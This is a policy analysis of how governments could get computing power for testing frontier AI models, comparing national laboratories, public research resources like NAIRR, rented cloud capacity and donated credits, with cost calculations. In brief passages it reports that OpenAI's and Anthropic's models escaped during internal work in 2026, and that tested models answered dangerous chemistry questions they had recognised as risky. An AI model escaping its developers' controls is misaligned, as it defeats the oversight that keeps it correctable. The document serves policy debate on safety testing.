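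Advocates can reply that testing needs only a small share of computing time, and that a testing office could buy it on the paid half of Lux without taking hours from any Genesis scientist. The office would need enough money, and AMD and other customers would have to leave enough time free. Contracts on Lux can run for up to five years, so the office could sign early to secure time for years when demand is high.

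A free share is riskier because the host laboratory could honour it in quiet months and ask for the hours back when a flagship project fell behind. An agreement would have to specify who gets the hours in that case, and perhaps allow testers to interrupt other jobs when a new model arrives. The department already divides its machines by fixed percentages, so the idea has a precedent. But it would need a reason to give testing priority, and at present its orders favour science.

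### What the laboratories have tested so far

The best-known work concerns nuclear risk. In 2024 Anthropic gave the NNSA access to one of its Claude models so that specialists could test in a classified setting whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 the company announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the laboratories to build a classifier that separates harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA supplied warning signs that it could share outside the classified system, and Anthropic used them to create artificial conversations for training and testing the classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96% of the time in early tests.

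Anthropic could not have done this alone, because it didn't know which questions should cause concern. But the work depended mainly on the NNSA's people, and much less on the size of its computers. It also produced a safeguard that Anthropic could run on its own systems, which suggests that the laboratories can share some of their knowledge with developers without revealing secrets.

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Los Alamos planned to use Venado on a classified network. OpenAI must therefore have allowed a copy of the models' weights onto a government computer, which is a useful precedent for other developers sharing theirs.

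It is a precedent for using a model, though, and a developer may be less generous when the aim is to find faults in its product. The laboratories' other AI work is similar. CSIS describes researchers at Sandia building tools to detect threats and a group at Livermore tracking the spread of nuclear technology. This experience in using models doesn't automatically make a laboratory good at measuring how dangerous those models are.

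### Bills that would give the department a testing role

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make these voluntary arrangements mandatory. It would require the Energy Secretary to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI, with classified testing. The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The department could demand these systems' code, training data and weights, and a company that deployed a covered system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

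The bill would let officials put closed models on a government cluster without the developers' consent. It would also make the department a regulator of AI companies that it now seeks as partners in Genesis. These roles could conflict, because a laboratory that depends on a company for donated computing time may hesitate to fail that company's model. If the department could demand model weights, it would also have a greater need for a machine that could protect them.

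The TEST AI Act is milder because it wouldn't compel any developer to take part. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, work with the department on testbeds for AI systems, using the laboratories' resources. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version in 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. Neither proposal has become law, so the department's testing still depends on agreements with developers.

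### The security risks of partnership

CSIS supports closer ties between the laboratories and AI companies but warns that these ties give spies more ways to get in. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on networks with no outside connection. The unclassified systems around them, where staff prepare data, train models and work with partners, are less isolated. If a company develops frontier AI there, an intruder seeking its trade secrets might also learn something about nuclear capabilities.

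Officials might also wrongly conclude that an ordinary attempt to steal a model was reconnaissance of nuclear systems, and retaliate much more strongly than they would against commercial espionage. CSIS sees some benefit in this, since a thief who knows the danger may stay away. But that deterrence depends on the thief knowing which systems are close to the nuclear ones, and in a shared environment the boundary is unclear.

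A careful attacker may not need to enter a laboratory, because Genesis is meant to move scientific data among laboratories, universities and companies, some of which have weaker defences. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group with ties to China, which has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to reach valuable data. It recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who joins the shared cloud, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also asks Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and policymakers to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure.

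In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil responds that the department's teams have been simulating AI-driven attacks on the platform since the start and fixing the weaknesses they find. This is good practice, but it can't do much to protect a partner's servers.

The worry about shared data applies less to testing than to the rest of Genesis, because a test needs one model, a few cleared staff and no exchange of scientific data. Officials could run it on an isolated machine without joining the wider platform. The worry about misreading an attack is greater for testing, because putting frontier weights inside a weapons laboratory would give foreign spies a commercial reason to break into a nuclear site. Putting the testing machine at a civilian laboratory would reduce that risk, but its staff would be further from the nuclear specialists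 and from the networks that hold the secret questions.

### A national AI laboratory outside the department

Some of these problems come from asking a science department to do testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department, which already oversees CAISI. CAISI would supervise the laboratory, which would study how AI models behave, develop ways to test them, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls.

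The centre would legally be a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government over the long term but has an outside manager. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories have the same status. The main attraction is that an independent centre could pay more than the civil service. The federation writes that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. The centre could also offer researchers the freedom to publish.

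The federation proposes two versions of the laboratory. A prototype would have a few dozen staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. Computing would cost only millions of dollars a year, because the laboratory would mostly experiment on models that others had already trained. It could buy its own GPUs or rent them. Recent centres of this type took about 18 months to set up.

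Setting up a new centre is slower than signing an agreement with an existing laboratory, and Commerce would also have to show that no existing body meets the need. The federation argues that laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley direct their AI work at scientific discovery, and that a defence-funded centre with AI expertise has a different mission. This is true today, but the argument would weaken if the Energy Department began testing frontier models regularly.

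The two routes could also work together. A Commerce laboratory could hire the testers and buy hours on Lux. The laboratory would avoid the cost of a machine and have a clear right to the time it had paid for. It would still have to go to the NNSA for tests that involve nuclear secrets.

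## The case for public computing power for researchers

A government testing office would answer the government's questions about a model, wherever it ran its tests, but it would do little for a university researcher who wants to check a company's published result. Advocates of a public research resource want the government to supply such researchers with compute too. They argue that companies own a growing share of the largest machines, which many experiments on large models need, so outsiders can repeat, check or challenge the companies' work only if the public pays for the computing. The ownership figures are good evidence of the companies' growing share, but the evidence that researchers are short of compute is more mixed.

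### Who owns the machines

In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers were government machines built for science, such as Summit at Oak Ridge. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems, found that companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so these percentages are approximate. But governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the real shift was probably larger.

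The performance of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company systems. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The most expensive government systems cost about $600 million each, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments share the remaining 29% with every other company, including xAI and the Chinese developers. These more recent figures measure something slightly different from the 80% figure, so they don't update it, but they give no sign that the trend has reversed.

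Pilz and colleagues accept that academics can rent chips instead of owning them, but say that renting more than a few thousand costs too much for most academics, even for a short time.

### What outside checks can catch

Lack of compute matters most for experiments that repeat a company's training with one thing changed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from computer vision. OpenAI's CLIP model, released in 2021, learned to link pictures with text. Researchers credited much of its success to its training objective, which rewarded the model for matching each picture to its own caption and no other. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues say this correction was delayed by three years, and think the delay led the field to settle on one approach too early. They consider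 university laboratories the ideal place for such comparisons, but many groups don't attempt them because of the cost.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the researchers who ran the later experiments worked at Google, a rival company with the computing power and a reason to check. Still, companies have less reason to publish a finding that would embarrass all of them, such as a flaw in a safeguard they share, so outsiders with enough computing power would add the most by investigating such problems.

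Researchers outside AI companies now build few large models of their own to use for comparison. Universities produced about 65% of large-scale models in 2012 and about 10% in 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite.

### How short of compute academics are

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing power available to them for one project. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use them for weeks. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU. One liberal arts college had only four gaming-class GPUs, in a desktop computer.

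The sample is small, and people who are unhappy with their computers may be more likely to answer a survey about them. But a much larger study points to similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 accepted papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs, but only about one in six disclosed a number. When the team surveyed authors, 46% of those whose answers it could compare with their papers reported using more GPUs than the papers stated.

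A median of four doesn't prove a shortage, since four may have been enough. Researchers also choose questions to fit the machines they have, so counting papers misses the experiments that nobody attempts.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers from groups with more computing power tended to get more citations. This is weak evidence that compute produces better research, because well-equipped groups are also better known and better connected. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading conferences on language processing, is more sceptical, judging by its title.

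The best evidence against a general shortage of compute is a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. More of them named talent than compute as the factor limiting their choice of projects, and they rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar hardware use. A later version of the study, *Resource Democratization*, reached the same conclusion with more than 500 participants.

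CSET published its survey in 2023, and the field has changed quickly since. By Hao and colleagues' count, the share of papers at eight major conferences that were about foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. In the CSET survey, the researchers who used the most compute were already the most worried about not having enough. So the typical AI researcher may well need colleagues or data more than computing power, but the minority who study large models, including many of those who would check the companies' claims, are more likely to lack computing power.

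### From a commission to an operations centre

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, recommended a national resource that would give researchers computing power and data. Congress had already ordered a task force to plan one. In January 2023 the task force proposed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That included $2.25 billion for computing and other resources, or $750 million every two years.

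The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, started a far smaller pilot in January 2024, built from existing public machines and donations. The initial machines had about 29,000 GPUs, but many were old or slow. CSET calculated that together they equalled roughly 5,000 of NVIDIA's H100s, then the standard chip for large AI systems. Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s. The computing time initially allocated would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not to train GPT-4.

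Donations filled part of the gap. Voltage Park, a cloud company, describes its gift of one million H100 GPU hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). The gift equals about 114 GPUs running for a year. The website veda.ng reports that the NSF estimates all private in-kind contributions at about $100 million over the first two years.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will build a single national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply machines. By the time of the award, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50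 states.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids, bars the centre from using any of the $35 million to acquire or operate the hardware that researchers use. The centre also can't run competitions to select and fund new machines. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months, and continued funding depends on whether money is available.

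| | Task force plan, 2023 | Operations centre award, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.6 billion over six years | $35 million over five years |
| Computing and other resources | $2.25 billion | Nothing for research machines |
| Everything else, per year | About $58 million | About $7 million |

The machines have to come from other NSF programmes, other agencies and companies. The largest new source is probably the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which NSF is funding separately and which costs about $457 million to build. Its hosts expect it to serve NAIRR users, but it also has to serve the rest of American science. NAIRR's office is secure, but its supply of computers is not, because companies can end their donations and other users compete for the public machines.

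American researchers request time on many shared supercomputers through a programme called ACCESS. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) notes that NSF's award for ACCESS ends in 2027. NSF also made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady. A researcher may get free computing time but still have no money to pay a student to use it.

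### How a researcher gets computing time

Slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) list the machines researchers can use, including 360 NVIDIA A100 GPUs at Indiana University, specialised Cerebras AI processors in Pittsburgh and Intel Gaudi processors in San Diego. The A100 is the generation before the H100. Software written for NVIDIA chips usually needs changes before it runs well on the Cerebras and Intel processors, so the total capacity overstates what any one team can use.

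Researchers usually begin with a start-up project. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide from Research Computing at the University of California, Riverside, explains that they use these projects to test their code, measure its speed and prepare a full proposal. The computing is free. A full project can run training jobs on hundreds of H100s or A100s, and some researchers instead ask for credits to query models from OpenAI or Anthropic. ACCESS works in a similar way, with quick approval for small requests and competitive review for large ones.

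This suits a doctoral student with a year to spend on a problem better than a tester who needs an answer within a month of a model's release. Credits also make researchers dependent on the company whose model they are studying.

Access is also less equal than its spread across 50 states suggests. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of the national shared machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Some concentration is natural because these universities employ many of the people who need large machines. But they also have staff who help write proposals, which a small college may not have.

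### What share goes to safety

One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security, and trust". In its announcements, NSF gives the number of teams and projects but doesn't break down computing time by subject, so any estimate of the share spent on safety is rough. Published papers offer one guide. Hao and colleagues sorted the papers in their study by field and put 86.4% under language and 5.7% under computer vision, which leaves about 8% for everything else, including security and methods for explaining what models do.

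If NAIRR's projects had the same mix, work labelled as security or explanation would get less than 8% of the total. The true share for safety could be higher, because a study of whether a chatbot deceives its users might count as language research. Eight per cent of the pilot's initial capacity would be about 400 H100s, which is within the range that the CAISI+ memo proposed for its entire secure cluster. But the memo's testers could have used all their GPUs at once, while NAIRR's capacity would be spread over many projects and several kinds of machine.

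A public sponsor also has its own preferences. In April 2025, NSF began terminating grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes. Public compute makes researchers less dependent on AI companies but more dependent on the government, which matters if they want to study a model that the government uses or promotes.

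### Programmes outside Washington

Other governments have started similar programmes, and the British one gives safety testers the clearest claim.

| Programme | Capacity or budget | Main users | Claim for testing or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge | Researchers and some companies | Priority access for UK AISI |
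| EU AI Factories | 19 sites selected by late 2025 | Start-ups, small firms and researchers | No reserved share known |
| Canada's compute strategy | Up to C$2 billion over five years, announced in 2024 | Companies and researchers | No reserved share known; the safety institute has its own budget |
| California's CalCompute | A plan without a machine under the 2025 law | Researchers and public-interest users | Safe AI is among its stated purposes |

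The British government promised its testing body priority access in November 2023, when it announced much of the money for these machines. Priority moves a tester up the queue but doesn't guarantee a set number of hours. Even with a new public supercomputer in the country, UK AISI has looked to the private sector for compute. When it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control, Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

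Europe's programme is larger and more commercial. Its AI Factories help European firms build and use AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a much bigger planned next stage of four or five "gigafactories" under European-led consortia, with about 100,000 processors each. xAI's Colossus 2 cluster already has about 550,000. A single gigafactory could supply a research programme far larger than NAIRR's pilot, but its owners would want paying customers, and safety researchers would have to compete with those customers for computing time unless the EU reserved some for them.

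Before Canada's new strategy, the country's shared research platform could meet only about 20% of the demand for GPUs. The strategy splits its money among private data centres, public supercomputers and help for smaller companies that need to buy computing time. California's law required a consortium to design CalCompute and report to the legislature by January 2027, but made the project depend on a later budget.

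Researchers outside the United States have another reason to want public computing power in their own countries. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The more widely used one returned internationally on July 1. A public supercomputer in Bristol would have protected a study of an open-weight model if the researchers had already downloaded a copy, but not a study of the two disabled models, because Anthropic held their weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of open models and the capacity to run them. They estimate that this capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that independent testing and the skilled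 people for it would cost tens of millions a year.

### Whether broad access spreads compute too thinly

A resource that serves 900 teams can't give any of them much computing power. CSET counted about 3.3 million GPU or node-hours in the pilot's initial allocation. Divided equally among the roughly 400 teams of the first 18 months, that would be about 8,250 hours each, or six weeks on one eight-GPU server if all were GPU-hours. The actual division was unequal and later donations added to the total, but the figure gives a rough sense of scale. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, some 340 times the pilot's initial capacity.

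Critics conclude that the money would achieve more if spent on a few large projects or on hiring people. Most of CSET's survey respondents chose grant funding as a useful form of government help, which partly supports this view, though many also chose compute.

Six weeks on a good server is enough to train a model that is useful for research. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how quickly academics could train known models from scratch with well-chosen software settings. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, took its developers three days on 64 GPUs. On four A100s the same training would take 18 days, down from 41 with ordinary settings. A version with 6.9 billion weights would take 32 days on eight H100s, so an average share of the pilot's hours could have covered one such run. Researchers can learn a lot from models of this size about how training shapes behaviour. They can also study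 larger open-weight models without training them, and Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most.

But open-weight models have grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the larger Pythia model. At one byte per weight, its weights alone would fill the memory of more than four standard H100 servers. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their institution's machines couldn't spread one job across several servers. Public weights alone don't let these researchers run a model this large, and neither would an equal share of a public machine if that share were a single server.

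Falling costs will make older models easier to reproduce. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that reproducing a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost less than $10 million in 2026. A public programme could therefore repeat important company experiments a few years later. That is soon enough to correct a scientific mistake like the one about CLIP, but too late to warn anyone about a model already in use.

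The two aims require dividing computing time differently. Small allocations to many universities train people and let unusual ideas get a first test, which matters if talent limits research more than computing power does. Checking the claims of leading companies requires a few allocations of at least several servers each, for teams that have shown they can use them. CSET warns that large-scale public compute could widen existing inequalities, and the usage figures from Allen and Taufer suggest that well-equipped universities would win most of the large awards. A programme meant to support independent scrutiny of large models has to accept some of that inequality, but it could limit the harm by requiring winners to include partners from smaller institutions. It would also need to reserve a fixed share for safety work, because reviewers who judge every proposal by its general scientific promise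 have no particular reason to favour attempts to reproduce someone else's result.

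## The case for renting capacity and testing on developers' systems

Supporters of renting think that governments are short of expertise and access rather than chips. To test a frontier model, a government needs staff who can design a good test and a developer willing to give them access. If it has both, it can rent the computing power. Buying is slow, and the machines soon go out of date. NVIDIA brings out a new generation of AI chips about every two years, while Discovery, the supercomputer planned for Oak Ridge, is not due until 2028. Many of the GPUs in the NAIRR pilot were already old or slow when it began. A renter can switch to newer chips when the contract ends.

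### What CAISI has done without a cluster

The best evidence for this view is CAISI's record. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could avoid the filters that blocked Hugging Face's engineers.

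NIST does not say whose machines ran these evaluations. The evidence is clearest for the open-weight DeepSeek V4, which CAISI ran on rented H200 and B200 GPUs, two recent NVIDIA chips. CAISI first checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a set of difficult science questions. The closed models very probably stayed on computers run by their developers or a cloud provider, since developers rarely hand over unencrypted weights.

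This record shows that a small office can test many models without its own cluster. It is weaker evidence that the tests were thorough, because the number of evaluations doesn't show how long each one took or how much access the testers had. The public also now has less information for judging the tests. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reported that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

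CAISI's recent troubles, none of which a secure cluster would have solved, support the claim that people are scarcer than chips. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. In the autumn the administration renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent head in November. According to AP, officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want its findings to be independent.

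Writing a test can also take much longer than running it. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a research agreement with CAISI in February 2025 and published the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, in October 2026. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the skill and capacity. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected 600 questions that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

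### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also offered to admit more outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they agreed to adopt safety policies that include audits and third-party evaluations.

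These arrangements are voluntary, and AP points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop working with them entirely. An evaluator who needs a contract renewed may also hesitate to publish a damaging result.

IFP instead wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects, the models that companies use internally, and how managers handle risk. This would cover internal training and testing, which a government cluster can't. OpenAI's models escaped during such work in July. Officials on site would have had some chance of noticing weak controls beforehand, though OpenAI's own staff, who knew the systems far better, did not prevent the escape.

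IFP also suggests that CAISI contract directly with the companies to support safety work, including by subsidizing computing power for their alignment teams, which try to make models behave as their makers intend. This would fund research on the newest models without anyone moving the weights. But the government would not control the computing power it paid for, and a company could respond by cutting its own spending on those teams. CAISI would also be funding companies whose models it is supposed to judge. IFP doesn't treat any of this as a substitute for a secure site, since it wants a government prototype as well.

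A government can get some access to AI systems by being a customer. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, drafted a clause in early 2026 that would give officials the right to evaluate AI systems sold to agencies. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the evaluations would cover safety and truthfulness, but also "unsolicited ideological content". Such a clause wouldn't cover models that developers keep for internal use or don't want to sell to the government.

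### What different contracts provide

The government has to find a machine for tests that don't run on a developer's system. It can rent one in several ways, and the cheapest tend to give the weakest guarantee.

| Arrangement | Price | Priority when chips are scarce | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand cloud | By the hour, for hours used | None beyond what is free at the time | The provider's normal controls |
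| Reserved capacity | Usually a lower hourly rate, but the customer pays for idle hours too | A contractual right for the agreed period | Depends on the site |
| Government cloud region | Usually higher than the ordinary cloud | Depends on whether the customer has reserved capacity there | Separate facilities and stricter staff rules; some regions accept classified work |
| Donated credits | Free until they run out | Whatever the donor allows | Depends on the donor's platform |

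A government region is a section of a commercial cloud that the provider keeps separate for government customers. An agency can reserve capacity inside one, so it doesn't have to choose between priority and security. But these regions have fewer machines than the ordinary cloud and may get the newest chips later. Even a region cleared for classified work may fall well short of SL-5.

Credits work like prepaid vouchers good only for computing, and they may be subject to the terms of another contract. Amazon's cloud business, for example, is offering federal science agencies and their partners up to $50 million in credits over three years. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that researchers must apply with a proposal and use the credits on existing contracts. Those conditions are reasonable for supporting science, but a testing office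 could hardly plan for an emergency under them.

### When owning becomes cheaper

The financial comparison depends mostly on how many hours a machine would be in use. The cost of one useful hour on an owned GPU is:

(purchase price ÷ years of life + yearly running cost) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours used)

IFP writes that one state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. If the rack holds 72 GPUs, as NVIDIA's large racks do, that is roughly $42,000 or more per GPU. Suppose that an eight-GPU server costs $400,000, or $50,000 per GPU, and stays useful for four years, and that electricity, space, repairs and operators cost $7,500 per GPU per year (8,760 hours). The four-year life and the $7,500 are assumptions for illustration.

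Each GPU then costs $20,000 a year, of which $12,500 is for the purchase and $7,500 is for running it. That comes to $2.28 per hour of use if the GPU runs constantly, $4.57 if it runs half the time, and $9.13 if it runs a quarter of the time. Owning is cheaper than renting when the share of hours used exceeds $2.28 divided by the hourly rental price. Rental prices vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so the table gives this break-even share for several prices.

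| Rental price per GPU-hour | Share of hours at which owning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| $2 | Never |
| $3 | 76% |
| $4 | 57% |
| $6 | 38% |
| $8 | 29% |

If faster chips make the machine obsolete after three years, the threshold at a $4 rental price rises from 57% to 69%. If the machine lasts six years, the threshold falls to 45%. A secure building makes owning harder to justify on cost alone. If it doubled the running cost, the threshold would be 78%, but the comparison would no longer be fair because an ordinary cloud doesn't provide the same protection.

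Testing comes in bursts, which favours renting. If 20 tests a year each filled a cluster of 320 GPUs for a week, the cluster would be busy 38% of the time. That size is in the middle of the range that the CAISI+ memo proposed. Owning the cluster would cost $6.4 million a year, while renting the same capacity for only those 20 weeks, at $4 per GPU-hour, would cost about $4.3 million. The owner could make up the difference by letting safety researchers use the idle weeks, as long as the researchers agreed to make way for urgent tests.

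This saving assumes that the office pays only while it is testing. The office pays for reserved capacity even when it sits idle, so on the same assumptions, owning is cheaper than reserving at any reserved price above $2.28 an hour, however little the office uses the machine. The large savings therefore come from on-demand renting, which doesn't guarantee that chips will be available when a new model arrives. Reserving still has an advantage over owning, because the office can leave when the contract ends instead of keeping old chips.

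The price difference in this example is also small, about $2 million a year, compared with at least $67 million to run the whole of CAISI+. A government could reasonably spend that much for more control, or use it to hire several more testers.

### Accepting credits from a donor

A government can also get computing capacity without paying for it, through donations. In October 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing Politico, reported that a new company called National Compute planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission. The company combines capacity from several cloud providers and laboratories and sells it to researchers, businesses and public agencies. It aims to gather 2 gigawatts by 2030. The list of donors that the White House announced on October 8 included $100 million from a company called AMP but did not include National Compute. It is unclear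 whether these are the same gift.

How much computing $100 million in donated credits provides depends on the price at which the donor counts each hour. At $4 per GPU-hour, the credits would pay for 25 million hours, or about 2,850 GPUs running for a year, which would be a large gift to a research programme. At $8, they would pay for half as much. The White House did not explain how it valued the pledges, how long they would last or how agencies would share them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*.

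The donors also have their own interests. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion, including $1.5 billion from NVIDIA and AMD, which gain when researchers build software for their chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged $500 million between them, and CAISI tests all three companies' models. Officials who hope for more credits next year may be more careful about criticising a donor, even if it makes no threat.

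Industry support is already part of Genesis. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that research teams applying for the larger grants had to have a private partner. Companies made up the largest group in the first 278 awards. Such support is less worrying for research on fusion or materials than it would be for model testing, because the donor's own models could be among those tested.

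National Compute also wants a role in testing. Its Grid Defense programme lets agencies write confidential tests for AI models, which an AI agent called Marshall runs. Antena 3 reports that the government can see the results, but developers decide for themselves whether to release the model. Keeping the tests confidential from developers is useful, but the agencies would still rely on a private company to run them honestly, using its agent on a private network backed by chipmakers and cloud providers. Each public user also gets $100 in credits, enough to run an eight-GPU server for about three hours at $4 per GPU-hour.

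### The argument over public AI

Some advocates of public ownership think this sort of dependence endangers national security. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in September 2024, proposed that the US government own and operate AI infrastructure, including cloud computing, and develop models itself. It also proposed regulating private AI companies like public utilities. Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked in government supercomputing, answered it almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He accepts that government has a role but thinks the proposal is based on a misunderstanding of both the industry and existing public programmes.

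The Vanderbilt paper argues that a company might withhold an essential service because its leaders disagree with government policy, citing Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. A public system would give officials an alternative. Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever cut off the government in this way. He finds it hard to imagine one doing so, because the company and the damage to its business would both outlast the president. He also doubts that public ownership would remove conflicts of interest, since politicians and officials have private interests too.

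They disagree even more about staff. According to the Vanderbilt paper, public AI would attract people who care about the mission and cost less than consultants, and who could then judge private suppliers' products. Lockwood calls this absurd. He thinks more AI experts will leave government than join it until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. CAISI's departures in 2026 fit his prediction. But a government that rents capacity also needs experts to design the tests and notice when a supplier's answer is wrong.

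On safety, the Vanderbilt paper proposes giving public employees and independent researchers government systems for building and testing frontier models. Lockwood replies that this would mean competing directly with the largest AI companies, which he considers impossible in practice. He argues that the models that matter will belong to companies, so the government will have to work with those companies anyway. He points out that the Energy Department and NSF have provided national computing through contractors for decades, without making chips or running every layer themselves.

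These objections are strong against a public version of the whole AI industry, but weaker against a few hundred GPUs for testing, which would not train a frontier model or compete with anyone. Lockwood also asks what happens to a data centre full of GPUs when Congress fails to pass a budget, and recalls that his employer, a contractor, had to cover his salary during such a lapse. This objection is also weaker against a test cluster, because an idle one would waste much less money than an idle training site. A lapse can also disrupt renting, by leaving an agency unable to sign or renew a contract.

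Lockwood is least convincing about security. He claims that companies protect the sites where they train frontier models at least as well as the government protects classified data centres. But according to IFP, no commercial site is close to SL-5. Lockwood also says the industry is not careless, a claim weakened by the later escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When the supplier is the problem

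Events in 2026 partly answer his question about suppliers. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed, apparently over whether the government could use the company's models for any lawful purpose. FedScoop reports that the dispute led to a governmentwide ban on the company. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

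This ban shows how quickly a government's relationship with a supplier can break down over terms of use, although the government imposed it, not the company. If the government had been renting its test machines from that supplier, officials would have had to find new ones during the dispute. They would not have had to do so if they had owned a cluster, but they would still have lost access to Anthropic's closed models.

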